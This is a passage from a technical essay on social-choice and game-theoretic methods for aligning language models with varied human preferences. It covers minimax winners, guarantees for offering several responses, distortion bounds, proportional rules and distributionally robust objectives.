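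Greenberg's main theorem gives a guarantee that depends on the number of dimensions instead of the number of options. Each response is represented as a point whose coordinates measure qualities such as length and formality. The theorem assumes that the available points form a closed, bounded region that includes every blend of two points in it. It also assumes that preferences are continuous and convex, so that a rater who likes two responses at least as much as a third also likes any blend of the two at least as much as the third. In d dimensions, if the majority required to defeat a response exceeds d/(d + 1), then there is a response that no other response defeats. Leaving ties aside again, its worst-case win rate is at least 1/(d + 1), which is 1/2 in one dimension, 1/3 in two and 1/11 in ten.

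Polarized raters can produce this limit. In two dimensions, suppose three equal groups of raters are at the corners of a triangle and each rater prefers the closer response. Moving a response inside the triangle a small step straight toward one side brings it closer to the two groups at the ends of that side. Two-thirds of the raters prefer the new response, so the old one wins only a third of the time.

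If raters' tastes are similar enough, a win rate of at least 0.36 can be guaranteed in any number of dimensions. In *On 64%-Majority Rule*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) formalized this similarity by restricting both individual preferences and their distribution over the population. They showed that requiring a 64% majority then eliminates all cycles, which corresponds to the 0.36 guarantee. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) showed that the mean voter's favorite response achieves it under weaker conditions.

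The simplest case shows where the number comes from. Each rater prefers the response closest to their ideal point, and the ideal points are spread evenly over a convex region. If the response at the region's center of mass is compared with any other, the raters who prefer the other response all lie beyond a flat boundary halfway between the two. By a standard theorem of geometry, a flat cut through the center of mass leaves at least (d/(d + 1))^d of a d-dimensional convex body on each side. The halfway boundary is further out than the parallel cut through the center, so at least that share of raters prefers the central response. This share is 1/2 in one dimension and 4/9 in two, and falls toward 1/e ≈ 0.368 as d grows. Majorities against the center therefore never reach 63.3%, just under the 64% of the title.

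It is unclear which of these limits applies to language models. A realistic description of text needs hundreds of dimensions, and Greenberg's limit is close to 0 with that many. Caplin and Nalebuff's limit would be useful, but raters who fall into separate camps, as they may on political questions, can violate its condition on the distribution. The center of mass must also correspond to a response that the model can write, and the point halfway between two good answers may correspond only to a bad one. Mixing guarantees a win rate of 1/2 without any of these assumptions.

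### How many responses does a mixture need?

A minimax winner may have to mix an enormous number of responses. Against a short list of opponents, however, a general property of linear programs implies that the best guarantee can be achieved exactly by mixing at most as many responses as there are opponents. In the example, mixing A and C is enough against the opponents A and B. If every response is a possible opponent, the limit is just the total number of responses, so it isn't useful.

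Two works from 1994 independently showed that a short list is still enough for a policy that is nearly as good. They are Althöfer (1994), in *On Sparse Approximations to Randomized Strategies and Convex Combinations*, and Lipton and Young (1994), in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*. In Lipton and Young's version, if the opponent has m responses, a list of

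k ≥ ln(m)/(2ε²)

responses, some of them possibly repeated, is enough to come within ε of the best guarantee. The policy just picks from the list with equal probability.

The proof draws the k entries of the list independently at random from a minimax winner. Against any fixed opponent response, the list's average win rate is then an average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with an expected value of at least 1/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, this average is 1/2 − ε or lower with probability at most e^(−2kε²), which is below 1/m if k exceeds ln(m)/(2ε²). The expected number of the m opponent responses against which the list does this badly is then below 1, so at least one list has an average win rate above 1/2 − ε against all of them.

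With a million possible responses and ε = 0.1, a list of 691 responses can guarantee a win rate of 0.4. Squaring the number of possible responses to a trillion only doubles the length of the list, to 1,382, while halving ε quadruples it. Anyone who can sample from a minimax winner can build a list by drawing responses at random. With a million possible responses, 922 draws produce a list that guarantees 0.4 with a probability of at least 99%.

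Althöfer's result applies to any mixture, not only to minimax winners. As restated in *Computing sparse approximations deterministically* (1996), it says that a short list can match a given mixture to within ε against every opponent at once. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds such a list without random draws.

Structured preferences often need far fewer responses than the formula suggests. In the cyclic example with m groups, take k responses evenly spaced around the circle, with m a multiple of k. The hardest opponent is just before one of them, and the list's win rate against it is 1/2 − 1/(2k) + 1/m. Five responses guarantee slightly more than 0.4, whether there are a hundred groups or a million. In general, though, the formula can't be improved much. In a comment on Lipton (2009), *When Min-Max is Wrong*, Young points out that random tables of wins and losses need lists of about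 log(m)/ε² responses, unless ε is very small. Those tables are not preference functions, so real preferences may need fewer responses.

In his post, Lipton also objects that minimax theory is based only on expected payoffs. He would rather play a game for pennies at a slight loss than a fair game for a million dollars. This objection hardly applies to win rates, because every comparison has the same stakes, and two policies with the same win rate against an opponent have the same variance in a single comparison.

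Lipton and Young also consider a player who chooses the best response from a list after seeing the opponent's response. The list can then be much shorter. With a million possible responses, a list of 76 is enough to ensure that at least one has a win rate of at least 0.4 against any given opponent response, compared with 691 for a blind draw.

### Offering several responses

Giving users several responses to choose from raises the win rate that can be guaranteed. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a model that shows k responses to each prompt and wins if the user prefers at least one of them to the opponent's single response. The guarantee rises from 1/2 to k/(k + 1), which is 2/3 for two responses, 0.8 for four and 0.9 for nine.

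Suppose we draw k + 1 responses independently from the same policy, give one of them at random to the opponent, and show the rest as the model's. Each user has a favorite among the k + 1, and by symmetry the opponent holds it with probability 1/(k + 1). So k draws from any policy beat one further draw from the same policy with probability at least k/(k + 1). This means that if the model knew the opponent's mixture of responses, it could reach k/(k + 1) by replying with k draws from that mixture. By the minimax theorem, a single way of choosing k responses then reaches k/(k + 1) against every opponent.

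That way of choosing might require a model that writes all k responses jointly, which is not how developers train language models. Cai and Zheng prove that sampling an ordinary policy k times is enough. They set up a game with k + 1 players, in which each submits one response and a player wins if the user strictly prefers that response to all the others. The game has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy π*, and no player can gain by switching to another. By symmetry, each player wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1). An opponent facing k responses sampled from π* is in the same position as a player who switches policies, so it also wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1). Cai and Zheng note that Charikar and colleagues found a similar result for populations of rankings in 2025, by a different proof.

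A win rate of k/(k + 1) is only what chance would give. The user sees k responses from the model and one from the opponent, so if all users chose at random, every policy would win with probability k/(k + 1). When the model gives a single response, the chance level is 1/2.

### Two responses for three groups

In the earlier cycle of equal groups with m = 3, the rankings are A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, and any single response has a worst-case win rate of 1/3. A model that always shows A and B does worst against C, which only the last group prefers to both, so its worst-case win rate is 2/3. The model can also randomize over pairs, but the result then depends on how the comparison is scored when the opponent submits a response that the model also shows.

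In their main results, Cai and Zheng count such a match as a win for the model. In some later results, they instead choose at random among the tied copies. The table gives the worst-case win rate under both rules.

| Choice of the two responses | A match counts as a win | Random choice among copies |
|---|---|---|
| always A and B | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| two different responses at random | 0.889 | 0.722 |
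| two independent draws, each response equally likely | 0.815 | 0.667 |

Much of the advantage in the middle column comes from matches, which are common because there are only three responses. The advantage shrinks as the number of responses grows. If every ranking of m responses is equally common, Cai and Zheng show that no choice of k responses can guarantee a win rate above k/(k + 1) · (1 + 1/m), even when matches count as wins. With k = 2, this limit is 0.889 for three responses and 0.667 for a thousand.

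Using several fixed responses avoids most of the loss in worst-case win rate that comes from using only one. With a hundred cyclic groups, one response has a worst-case win rate of 0.01, but two responses half a circle apart have a worst-case win rate of 0.51. "Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority", another paper by Charikar and colleagues, is among the earlier results that Cai and Zheng build on. It shows that however users rank the responses, there is always a set of six such that no other response is preferred to all six by more than half of the users.

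### Sampling a minimax winner k times

Cai and Zheng show that drawing more responses from an ordinary minimax winner may not raise its win rate at all. Suppose 51% of users prefer A to B and the rest prefer B. The minimax winner always plays A, so every additional draw is also A. Its win rate against B stays at 0.51, even though showing both responses would give every user the one they prefer.

To guarantee a win rate of k/(k + 1), the model must give some probability to every response that is the favorite of more than 1/(k + 1) of users. Otherwise, an opponent could always play the omitted response and win more than 1/(k + 1) of the time. With four responses (k = 4), the threshold is 20% of users.

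This diversity can lower the win rate when users see only one response. Suppose 80% of users prefer A, 20% prefer B, and k = 4. Cai and Zheng's equilibrium policy plays A only 59% of the time. Four draws from it win about 98% of comparisons with either A or B, if matches count as wins. If matches count as half a win, a single draw has a win rate of only 38% against an opponent that always plays A, while always playing A would guarantee 50%. Always playing A also meets the four-response guarantee of k/(k + 1) = 80% exactly, since 80% of users prefer A to B. A policy can therefore reach k/(k + 1) without being an equilibrium, and the guarantee alone isn't a reason to choose one of these policies over the other.

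A more general bound applies when a developer prepares a policy for k responses but samples s responses from it. The worst-case win rate is at least s/(k + 1) if s is smaller than k, and at least k/(k + 1) otherwise. For example, a policy prepared for four responses guarantees a win rate of at least 0.4 when the developer samples two responses and 0.2 when the developer samples one.

### Opponents that also offer several responses

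If the opponent shows ℓ ≤ k + 1 responses, the same equilibrium policy still guarantees a win rate of (k + 1 − ℓ)/(k + 1). Each of the opponent's responses beats all k of the model's with probability at most 1/(k + 1), so at least one does with probability at most ℓ/(k + 1). For example, an opponent with three responses wins at most half the time against a model with five.

This bound holds even if the opponent plans its ℓ responses as a set. If the opponent must draw them independently from one policy, as a model sampled ℓ times does, Cai and Zheng prove a better guarantee of k/(k + ℓ). With k = 4 and ℓ = 2, this is 0.67 instead of 0.6. By the same symmetry argument, if all k + ℓ responses are drawn from a common policy, the user's favorite is one of the model's k with probability k/(k + ℓ). No better guarantee is possible in general, because users who choose at random again produce exactly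 this win rate. For an opponent that plans its set, the best possible guarantee is between the two formulas, but Cai and Zheng do not determine where it lies.

All these results assume that someone picks the user's favorite correctly. Cai and Zheng acknowledge that people may not want to read many responses, and that a model that chooses for them will make mistakes. They report no experiments with language models, so it is unknown how close a trained model would come to these guarantees.

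The results also assume that each user ranks the responses, or attaches a possibly noisy value to each one that doesn't depend on the alternatives. Some tables of pairwise preferences can't arise this way. The judge's table in the A, B, C example can't, because its three probabilities sum to more than consistent rankings allow. Even when a table can, it may not determine the result for k responses. In an example from Cai and Zheng, two copies of A compete against one B, and A and B are equally good. The pair wins 2/3 of the time if the user's valuation of each copy varies independently, but only 1/2 if both copies always get the same value. Ordinary pairwise data can't distinguish these cases, so a developer who plans to show several responses needs data on how users choose from sets.

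## What does the guarantee cost against the opponent that turns up?

A minimax winner wins at least half of its comparisons with any opponent, but against some it wins only half. In the running example, A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.6, and C beats A with 0.7. The minimax winner plays A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and it wins exactly 0.5 against each. Suppose the opponent always plays B, which has the lowest average win rate of the three. A policy that always plays A wins 0.9 against it, so the minimax winner gives up 0.4 of win rate.

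### Why a minimax winner ties with its own responses

Any policy wins half the time against a copy of itself. For a minimax winner π*, that half is the average of its win rates against the responses it plays, weighted by how often it plays them:

Σ π*(y) P(π* ≻ y) = 1/2.

None of these win rates can be below 1/2, because π* wins at least half the time against everything. If one were above 1/2, the average would be too. So π* has a win rate of exactly 1/2 against every response it plays.

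If there are several minimax winners, they tie with one another, and the same argument shows that each ties with every response that any of the others plays. A minimax winner can therefore gain only against responses that no minimax winner plays. Brandl (2016) restates a theorem of Raghavan in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* which implies that each of those responses loses to at least one minimax winner. Brill, Freeman and Conitzer (2021) explain in *Computing Possible and Necessary Equilibrium Actions (and Bipartisan Set Winners)* that a minimax winner that plays every response found in any minimax winner beats all of them.

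How many opponents this leaves as ties depends on the preferences. Brandl calculates this for random preference tables with n responses. Every set with an odd number of responses has the same chance, 2^−(n−1), of being the set the minimax winner plays, and even-sized sets have none. The minimax winner therefore ties with half of the responses on average. But in these random tables, no response is generally better than another. In the voter simulations described earlier, minimax winners used fewer than four options on average, so they could beat most opponents.

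The tie also gives up nothing if no policy could do better against that opponent. Under Bradley–Terry, the top-scoring response is the best reply to every opponent, so a policy that always plays it gets the highest possible win rate against whichever one turns up.

### Minimizing regret instead

A policy's regret against an opponent is the win rate of the best reply minus the policy's own win rate. Minimax regret, a criterion from decision theory, picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the example, the best replies win 0.7 against A, 0.9 against B and 0.6 against C, so the regrets of a policy with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C are

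- 0.2 p_A + 0.6 p_B against A
- 0.4 p_B + 0.5 p_C against B
- 0.3 p_A + 0.1 p_C against C.

All three regrets equal 0.2 when the policy plays A with probability 4/7, B with 1/7 and C with 2/7, and no policy has a smaller maximum regret. To see why, suppose the opponent draws its response from the minimax winner. Every mixture of A, B and C then wins half the time, while a player who saw each draw before replying would win (0.7 + 2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.6)/7 = 0.7 of the time. Any policy's regret therefore averages 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 over the draws, and its largest regret can't be lower than that average.

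To find the highest regret, we only need to check single responses. The best reply to a mixture can't adapt to whichever response is drawn, so regret against the mixture is never higher than the average regret against the responses in it.

| Policy | against A | against B | against C | lowest | largest regret | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimax winner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
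| minimax regret | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| always A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| always C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.53 |

Minimax regret does not guarantee a win rate of at least one half. Its policy loses 60% of its comparisons with an opponent that always plays C, but wins 70% against one that always plays B. The minimax winner does better only if the opponent plays C more than twice as often as B. A developer who considers that unlikely has good reason to prefer minimax regret.

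Another drawback of regret is that it depends on responses that neither policy would play. Add a response E that always beats B and always loses to A and C. The minimax winner stays the same, since it already wins 5/7 of its comparisons with E. But the best reply to B now has a win rate of 1 instead of 0.9, and the minimax-regret policy moves to 5/7 A, 1/7 B and 1/7 C. It never plays E, yet its worst-case win rate falls from 0.4 to 0.37. This makes regret awkward to use with language models, because the best reply to an opponent may be a text that nobody has written. Computing a policy's worst-case win rate over a list of opponents takes only its own results, but computing its regret also requires an estimate of what the best possible policy would have scored.

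### Maximizing the average

A developer who knows how often each opponent appears can maximize the average win rate against that mixture, and needs neither criterion. This average is linear in the policy, so some single response always attains the maximum, and randomizing cannot improve on it. If the mixture gives equal weight to every response in a pool, maximizing the average is the Borda criterion, which picks A in the example.

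As shown earlier, adding copies of a response to the pool can change which response has the highest average win rate. This table gives these averages for a pool with one A, one B and one or more copies of C.

| Copies of C | A | B | C | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.567 | 0.400 | 0.533 | A |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.525 | C |
| 6 | 0.400 | 0.525 | 0.513 | B |

Any of the three can rank first, depending only on how many times C appears. Adding more copies of C doesn't change the lowest win rates or the largest regrets, because C was already one of the opponents.

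Reweighting the responses can repair the average. Halpern and colleagues describe a method for reward models, by Procaccia and colleagues, that weights each response by the share of the response space that is closer to it than to any other response. Near-copies then split a weight instead of each getting a full one. The weights still depend on how the developer measures the distance between two texts, so the developer still chooses the mixture indirectly by choosing that measure.

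When one option is widely popular, maximizing the worst-case win rate can lower the win rate against the actual opponent only slightly. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies from the MovieLens dataset and drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons from them in each trial. Against an opponent that picks a movie uniformly at random, the minimax winner won 77.1% of comparisons, while the Borda criterion, which optimizes for that opponent, won 77.8%.

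### What the guarantee implies for users' satisfaction

A win rate measures how many users prefer a response, but not how strongly. Distortion measures how much average utility a method can lose because this information is missing. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population of users that makes this ratio largest.

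They assume that each user attaches a utility u between 0 and 1 to every response and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, choosing x over y with probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))). The number κ is the same for everyone and measures how reliably choices follow utilities. Users can disagree in any way. With unlimited comparisons on one prompt, the minimax winner's distortion is

D = (κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ)).

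If users choose a perfect response over a worthless one 99% of the time, κ is about 4.6 and D is 2.34. The minimax winner then achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility. If users choose the perfect response 90% of the time, D is 1.37, and at 99.9% it is 3.46. More reliable users weaken the guarantee because a user who always picks the better response doesn't reveal how much better it is.

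The proof applies the minimax winner's guarantee to one particular opponent, the policy with the highest average utility. Consider a user's margin for x over y, which is the probability of choosing x minus the probability of choosing y. As u(x) − u(y) grows from 0, the margin rises with an initial slope of κ/2 and then flattens, reaching only c = (1 − e^(−κ))/(1 + e^(−κ)) at a difference of 1. These two facts give

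margin ≤ (κ/2) u(x) − c u(y).

When x is drawn from the minimax winner and y from the best policy, the average margin over users can't be negative, because the minimax winner wins at least half the time. So κ/2 times the minimax winner's average utility is at least c times the best policy's. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most D = (κ/2)/c times the minimax winner's. The developer doesn't need to identify the best policy, because the guarantee holds against every opponent, including that one.

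No method can guarantee a lower distortion when there are many responses and each user makes only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population whose best response can't be identified from the data. For example, with κ = 4.6, suppose 2.3% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and the others 0. The remaining users give the special response 0 and each of the others 0.01. Every pair then splits 50–50, so no one can tell from the comparisons which response is special. Its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other, and when there are many responses, any method will usually miss it.

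Several comparisons per user could help, because a method might use the pattern in one user's choices to find the special response. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain structural conditions, two comparisons per user are enough to recover the mix of user types. But the minimax winner uses only the overall win rate for each pair, so its distortion stays the same.

The worst case also requires strong disagreement among users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* includes a bound that shrinks when users agree. It implies that the minimax winner falls short of the best single policy's average utility by at most D − 1 times a gap. The gap is how much higher average utility would be if every user got their own favorite instead of the best single policy. If everyone shares a favorite, the gap is zero and the minimax winner matches the best policy's average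 utility.

### Distortion near a reference policy

The same bound D holds when the policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of a reference policy, if the opponent and the best policy are under the same limit. The proof doesn't change, because the best policy within the limit is still one of the opponents. Gölz and colleagues show that the bound holds for any reference policy, any limit, and any way of sampling comparison pairs that gives every pair some chance of appearing.

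Standard RLHF has no such protection. Without a KL limit, it follows the Borda criterion and its distortion is at most D², but with a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in κ. The following numbers come from adapting a construction by Gölz and colleagues, again with κ = 4.6.

| | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of users | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |

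Response a has an average utility of 0.21 and beats b in 70% of direct comparisons, while b has an average utility of 0.04. But b wins 4.9% of its comparisons with c, and a wins 4.6%, so if nearly all the data compare a or b with c, the reward model scores b above a. This does no harm if the policy can always play c. But if the reference policy almost never plays c and the KL limit keeps it rare, training moves the policy toward b, despite its lower average utility. A minimax winner under the same limit favors a, because its opponents can't play c often either.

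With a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, the guarantee compares the trained policy only with policies that are no further from the reference than it is. The guarantee is therefore weak when the penalty is large. For example, a policy identical to the reference has a distortion of 1 because it is compared only with itself.

### When a small majority takes everything

A policy can have high average utility and still ignore a large minority. If 51% of users prefer A to B, the minimax winner always plays A, and Kim and colleagues point out that RLHF without a KL penalty does the same. If 2% of users switched their preference from A to B, both would always play B.

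This improves the guarantee very little. A policy that plays A 51% of the time and B 49% of the time still has a win rate of 0.495 against an opponent that always plays A. With two responses, playing each in proportion to its support keeps the worst-case win rate at or above 0.4375, the value when support is split 75% to 25%. Playing both gives about 50% of users their favorite at any one time, instead of 51%, but the same 49% don't lose every time.

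With more than two responses, pairwise data don't determine how many users have each response as their favorite, so Kim and colleagues use an upper limit. Users whose favorite is y choose it in every comparison, so their share of the population can't exceed y's lowest win rate against any other response. Kim and colleagues' rule plays each response with probability proportional to this lowest win rate, the same number the Simpson–Kramer rule uses to pick a single winner. If the lowest win rates add up to S, every response gets a probability of at least 1/S times the share of users who like it best.

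In the earlier example with a polarizing response D, the minimax winner never plays D, although 45% of raters like it best. The lowest win rates are 0.45 for D and 1/3 for each of A, B and C, which sum to S = 1.45. The proportional rule therefore plays D with probability 0.31 and the others with 0.23 each. D gets 69% of its proportional share, and the worst-case win rate falls only from 0.5 to 0.484. The rule's main drawback is that the other 55% of raters, who all rank D last, get D almost a third of the time.

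Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both always play a Condorcet winner when one exists and guarantee every response a fixed fraction of its share. They therefore add a setting that shifts probability toward responses whose lowest win rates are higher. At one extreme it gives the proportional rule, and at the other the Simpson–Kramer rule. In the movie experiment, moving from the proportional rule to the Simpson–Kramer rule raised the win rate against a uniform opponent from 0.60 to 0.78. The worst-represented movie's share, relative to its number of first-place votes, fell from 49% to zero. The minimax winner also scored zero on that measure. The proportional rule's win rate was 17 percentage points lower than the minimax winner's, a much larger gap than in the small examples.

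The trade-off was less clear with language models. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and compared their method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on labeled pairs without a separate reward model. On invented questions about favorite colors, the proportional version won 62% of its comparisons with the original model, and DPO won 86%. On ordinary prompts where groups of simulated users wanted different writing styles, the proportional version won 84.0% and DPO won 84.8%. The worst-represented group received 50% of its share under the proportional version and 38% under DPO. Kim and colleagues caution that errors by GPT-4.1, which classified the responses in this test, may have hidden part of the trade-off. These win rates are against a fixed opponent, so they don't show how much proportionality lowers the worst-case win rate.

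A system that knows something about its users can give different groups different mixtures. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* presents a method for learning such a policy that achieves the bound D for every group in a list chosen in advance, even when the groups overlap. The paper tests the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six groups defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. It measures each group's distortion against the best fixed mixture for that group. The minimax winner for the whole population had an average distortion of 1.28 for its worst-served group. The uniform mixture was fairer, at 1.12, and the group-based policy was fairer still, at 1.08. However, the group-based policy requires each user's group memberships both in training and in use, whereas the proportional rule requires only the comparisons.

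## How can the opponents be limited to those near a known distribution?

Distributionally robust optimization is a compromise between finding a minimax winner, which accounts for every possible opponent, including many that a developer has no reason to expect, and training a policy against a single predicted opponent. The developer picks a distance and a nominal opponent μ, the best available guess about whom the policy will meet. The objective is to maximize the policy's lowest win rate against any opponent within that distance of μ.

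*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf about a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand, and describes it as a blend of stochastic programming and robust optimization. Stochastic programming optimizes for a single distribution, so an error in that distribution can lead to a bad decision. Robust optimization guards equally against every outcome in a set, which can make it too conservative. The developer can adjust the radius of the set of nearby distributions, called the ambiguity set. At radius zero, the objective is the ordinary win rate against μ. As the radius grows, the objective approaches the worst-case win rate over all the opponents μ could produce.

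### Total variation, chi-squared and density ratios

The policy has a win rate w(y′) against each response y′, and its win rate against an opponent ν is the average of w under ν. The hardest opponent therefore shifts probability in the known distribution from responses with high w to responses with low w. The bound on its distance from the known distribution limits how much probability it can shift.

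In the running example, a policy that always plays A has w = 0.5 against A, 0.9 against B and 0.3 against C. Suppose μ gives each of the three probability 1/3.

| Opponents allowed | Hardest opponent's shares of A, B, C | Win rate of "always A" |
|---|---|---|
| μ only | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.567 |
| total variation up to 0.1 | 0.33, 0.23, 0.43 | 0.507 |
| KL divergence up to 0.1 | 0.34, 0.15, 0.51 | 0.460 |
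| chi-squared up to 0.25 | 0.38, 0.11, 0.51 | 0.442 |
| density ratio up to 1.5 (CVaR at 2/3) | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0.400 |
| any opponent | 0, 0, 1 | 0.300 |

The radii are in different units, so the order of the rows doesn't show that one distance is more cautious than another.

**Total variation** is the largest difference between the probabilities that ν and μ give to any set of responses. With a radius of δ, the opponent can move a probability of δ from the responses with the highest w to the response with the lowest. Here it moves 0.1 from B to C, which lowers the win rate by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.06. This set includes every opponent that behaves like μ 90% of the time and does anything else the other 10%, as when an unknown newcomer takes a tenth of the market. A newcomer that always plays C would lower the win rate only to 0.54, because it would replace all of μ's responses in proportion,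 not just those with the highest w.

**Chi-squared** divergence is the average under μ of (ν/μ − 1)². Let m be the mean of w under μ and Var its variance, and write h = ν/μ − 1. Probabilities sum to 1, so h averages to zero under μ, and the win rate against ν is m plus the average of h·(w − m). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a radius of ρ gives

win rate ≥ m − √(ρ · Var).

In the example, Var is 0.0622, so the bound is 0.567 − √(0.25 × 0.0622) = 0.442. The opponent reaches it by making h proportional to m − w, provided no probability becomes negative. In the example, this condition holds up to ρ = 0.56. For larger ρ, the formula is still a valid lower bound, but the true worst-case win rate is higher.

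**CVaR** comes from capping the density ratio ν(y′)/μ(y′) at 1/α. The hardest opponent gives each response the most probability the cap allows, starting with the lowest w, until the probabilities sum to 1. The win rate against it is the average of w over the worst fraction α of μ, which is the CVaR at level α. With α = 2/3, each response can have a probability of at most 0.5, so the opponent plays C and A half the time each, and the win rate is (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.4.

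The distances also differ in whether they let the opponent use strategies that the nominal distribution μ never plays. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), an earlier review, reports that total variation can add outcomes that the nominal distribution lacks, while KL divergence can suppress existing outcomes but not add new ones. Suppose μ plays A half the time and B half the time, and never plays C. Always playing A then wins 0.7 on average. A total variation limit of 0.1 lets the opponent play C a tenth of the time, and the win rate falls to 0.64. With a KL, chi-squared or density-ratio limit of any size, the opponent can never play C, so the win rate stays at or above 0.5.

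A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so the opponent could play C, but playing it often would take a large KL divergence. Always playing a text to which μ gives probability e^(−100), for example, takes a divergence of 100. Reversing the arguments of the KL divergence lets the opponent play new texts at a small divergence. An opponent that follows μ 90% of the time and otherwise plays C has a reversed divergence of log(1/0.9), or 0.105, even if μ never plays C. A developer who worries about new kinds of competitor should therefore be wary of the usual KL ball.

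### The soft minimum

Instead of a hard limit, a developer can charge the opponent for moving away from μ. The 2019 review describes one reason to do so: a hard limit treats all distributions inside the set equally and ignores those outside it completely. With a price of τ per unit of KL divergence, the opponent minimizes

(average of w under ν) + τ · KL(ν‖μ).

The minimum has a closed form,

−τ log E_μ[exp(−w(y′)/τ)],

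which behaves like a softened version of the lowest w. To derive it, let Z be the expectation inside the logarithm, and define the tilted opponent ν_τ(y′) = μ(y′) exp(−w(y′)/τ)/Z. Taking the logarithm of this definition and rearranging gives, for every ν,

(average of w under ν) + τ · KL(ν‖μ) = −τ log Z + τ · KL(ν‖ν_τ).

Only the last term depends on ν. It is never negative, and it is zero when ν = ν_τ, so the tilted opponent attains the minimum. Kuhn and colleagues present an equivalent identity as the Donsker–Varadhan formula and note its link to the entropic risk, a standard risk measure.

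For "always A" the soft minimum is 0.537 at τ = 1 and 0.397 at τ = 0.1. Both values include the opponent's penalty for moving away from the known distribution, so neither is an observable win rate. At τ = 0.1 the tilted opponent plays C 88% of the time and A 12%. The policy's win rate against it is only 0.325, and the penalty adds the other 0.072. As τ falls to zero the soft minimum approaches 0.3, the lowest w, and as τ rises it approaches the mean of 0.567.

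The soft minimum also solves the problem with a hard KL limit. An opponent within radius ρ pays at most τρ, so the policy's win rate against it is at least the soft minimum minus τρ. This is true for every τ, and the best choice makes it exact:

lowest win rate within radius ρ = max over τ > 0 of { −τ log E_μ[exp(−w/τ)] − τρ }.

In the example, a radius of 0.1 corresponds to τ ≈ 0.5 and a win rate of 0.460. Since w already averages over the policy's randomness, the caution applies only to the opponent.

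*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) uses the soft minimum in a method that also allows for uncertain preferences. The method penalizes the opponent for moving away from both the reference policy and the policy that generated the training data. Together, these penalties equal a single penalty for moving away from a geometric mixture of the two policies, plus a constant, so this mixture takes the role of μ.

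In the first version of the paper, the displayed formula lacks the factor in front of the logarithm (τ here, β in the paper). If the policy wins half the time against every opponent, the soft minimum should be 0.5 for any τ, but the displayed formula gives 0.5/β, which is 5 at β = 0.1. Implementing the formula as displayed would, at that β, give the win rate ten times too much weight relative to the policy's own KL penalty. The error matters less for the final algorithm, which uses a rescaled objective with tunable weights.

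### The regularized game as a soft minimum

Nash learning from human feedback, the method of Munos and colleagues, also has a soft minimum inside it. In its regularized form, the policy π maximizes and the opponent ν minimizes

P(π ≻ ν) − τ · KL(π‖π_ref) + τ · KL(ν‖π_ref).

For a fixed π, the opponent's part of this problem is exactly the one above, with the reference policy as the nominal opponent. So the game is equivalent to maximizing

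−τ log E_{y′∼π_ref}[exp(−P(π ≻ y′)/τ)] − τ · KL(π‖π_ref).

Under this interpretation, the method trains a policy to do well against the reference policy and policies close to it. Munos and colleagues instead introduce the penalty for cases where the preference model is more accurate near the reference policy, or where the solution has to stay close to a policy known to be safe. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) also gives the first reason, and calls the minimizing player an "enhancer" because it is meant to help the main policy learn. Neither paper's argument implies that future competitors will resemble the reference policy.

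Munos and colleagues prove that the regularized game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalties make the objective strictly concave in the policy and strictly convex in the opponent. This rules out the multiple equilibria that a preference game without the penalties can have.

However, the same coefficient τ restrains both players. Raising τ weakens the opponent, which on its own would let the policy take more risks, but it also pulls the policy toward the reference. The table compares the game's solution with that of a variant that penalizes only the opponent, using the running example and a reference policy that plays A, B and C equally often.

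| τ | Both players pay | Only the opponent pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% A, 33% B, 33% C | always A |
| 1 | 35% A, 30% B, 35% C | 60% A, 40% C |
| 0.1 | 28% A, 20% B, 52% C | 24% A, 9% B, 67% C |
| close to 0 | 14% A, 29% B, 57% C | 14% A, 29% B, 57% C |

A large τ leads to A, the best reply to the reference policy, when only the opponent is penalized for departing from the reference policy, but to the reference policy itself when both players are penalized. In the second case, a developer who raises τ because the likely opponents are well known will get a policy that barely exploits them. Separate coefficients for the two players would avoid this, but the game would no longer be symmetric, so a solution could no longer use one policy for both players.

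The symmetry does give the equilibrium π* a simple guarantee. Its regularized score is at least 1/2 against every opponent, so

P(π* ≻ ν) ≥ 1/2 + τ · KL(π*‖π_ref) − τ · KL(ν‖π_ref).

The guaranteed win rate falls steadily as the opponent moves away from the known distribution. At τ = 0.1, the guaranteed win rate against an opponent that always plays C is 0.398, and the actual win rate is 0.464.

### How fast the sets grow

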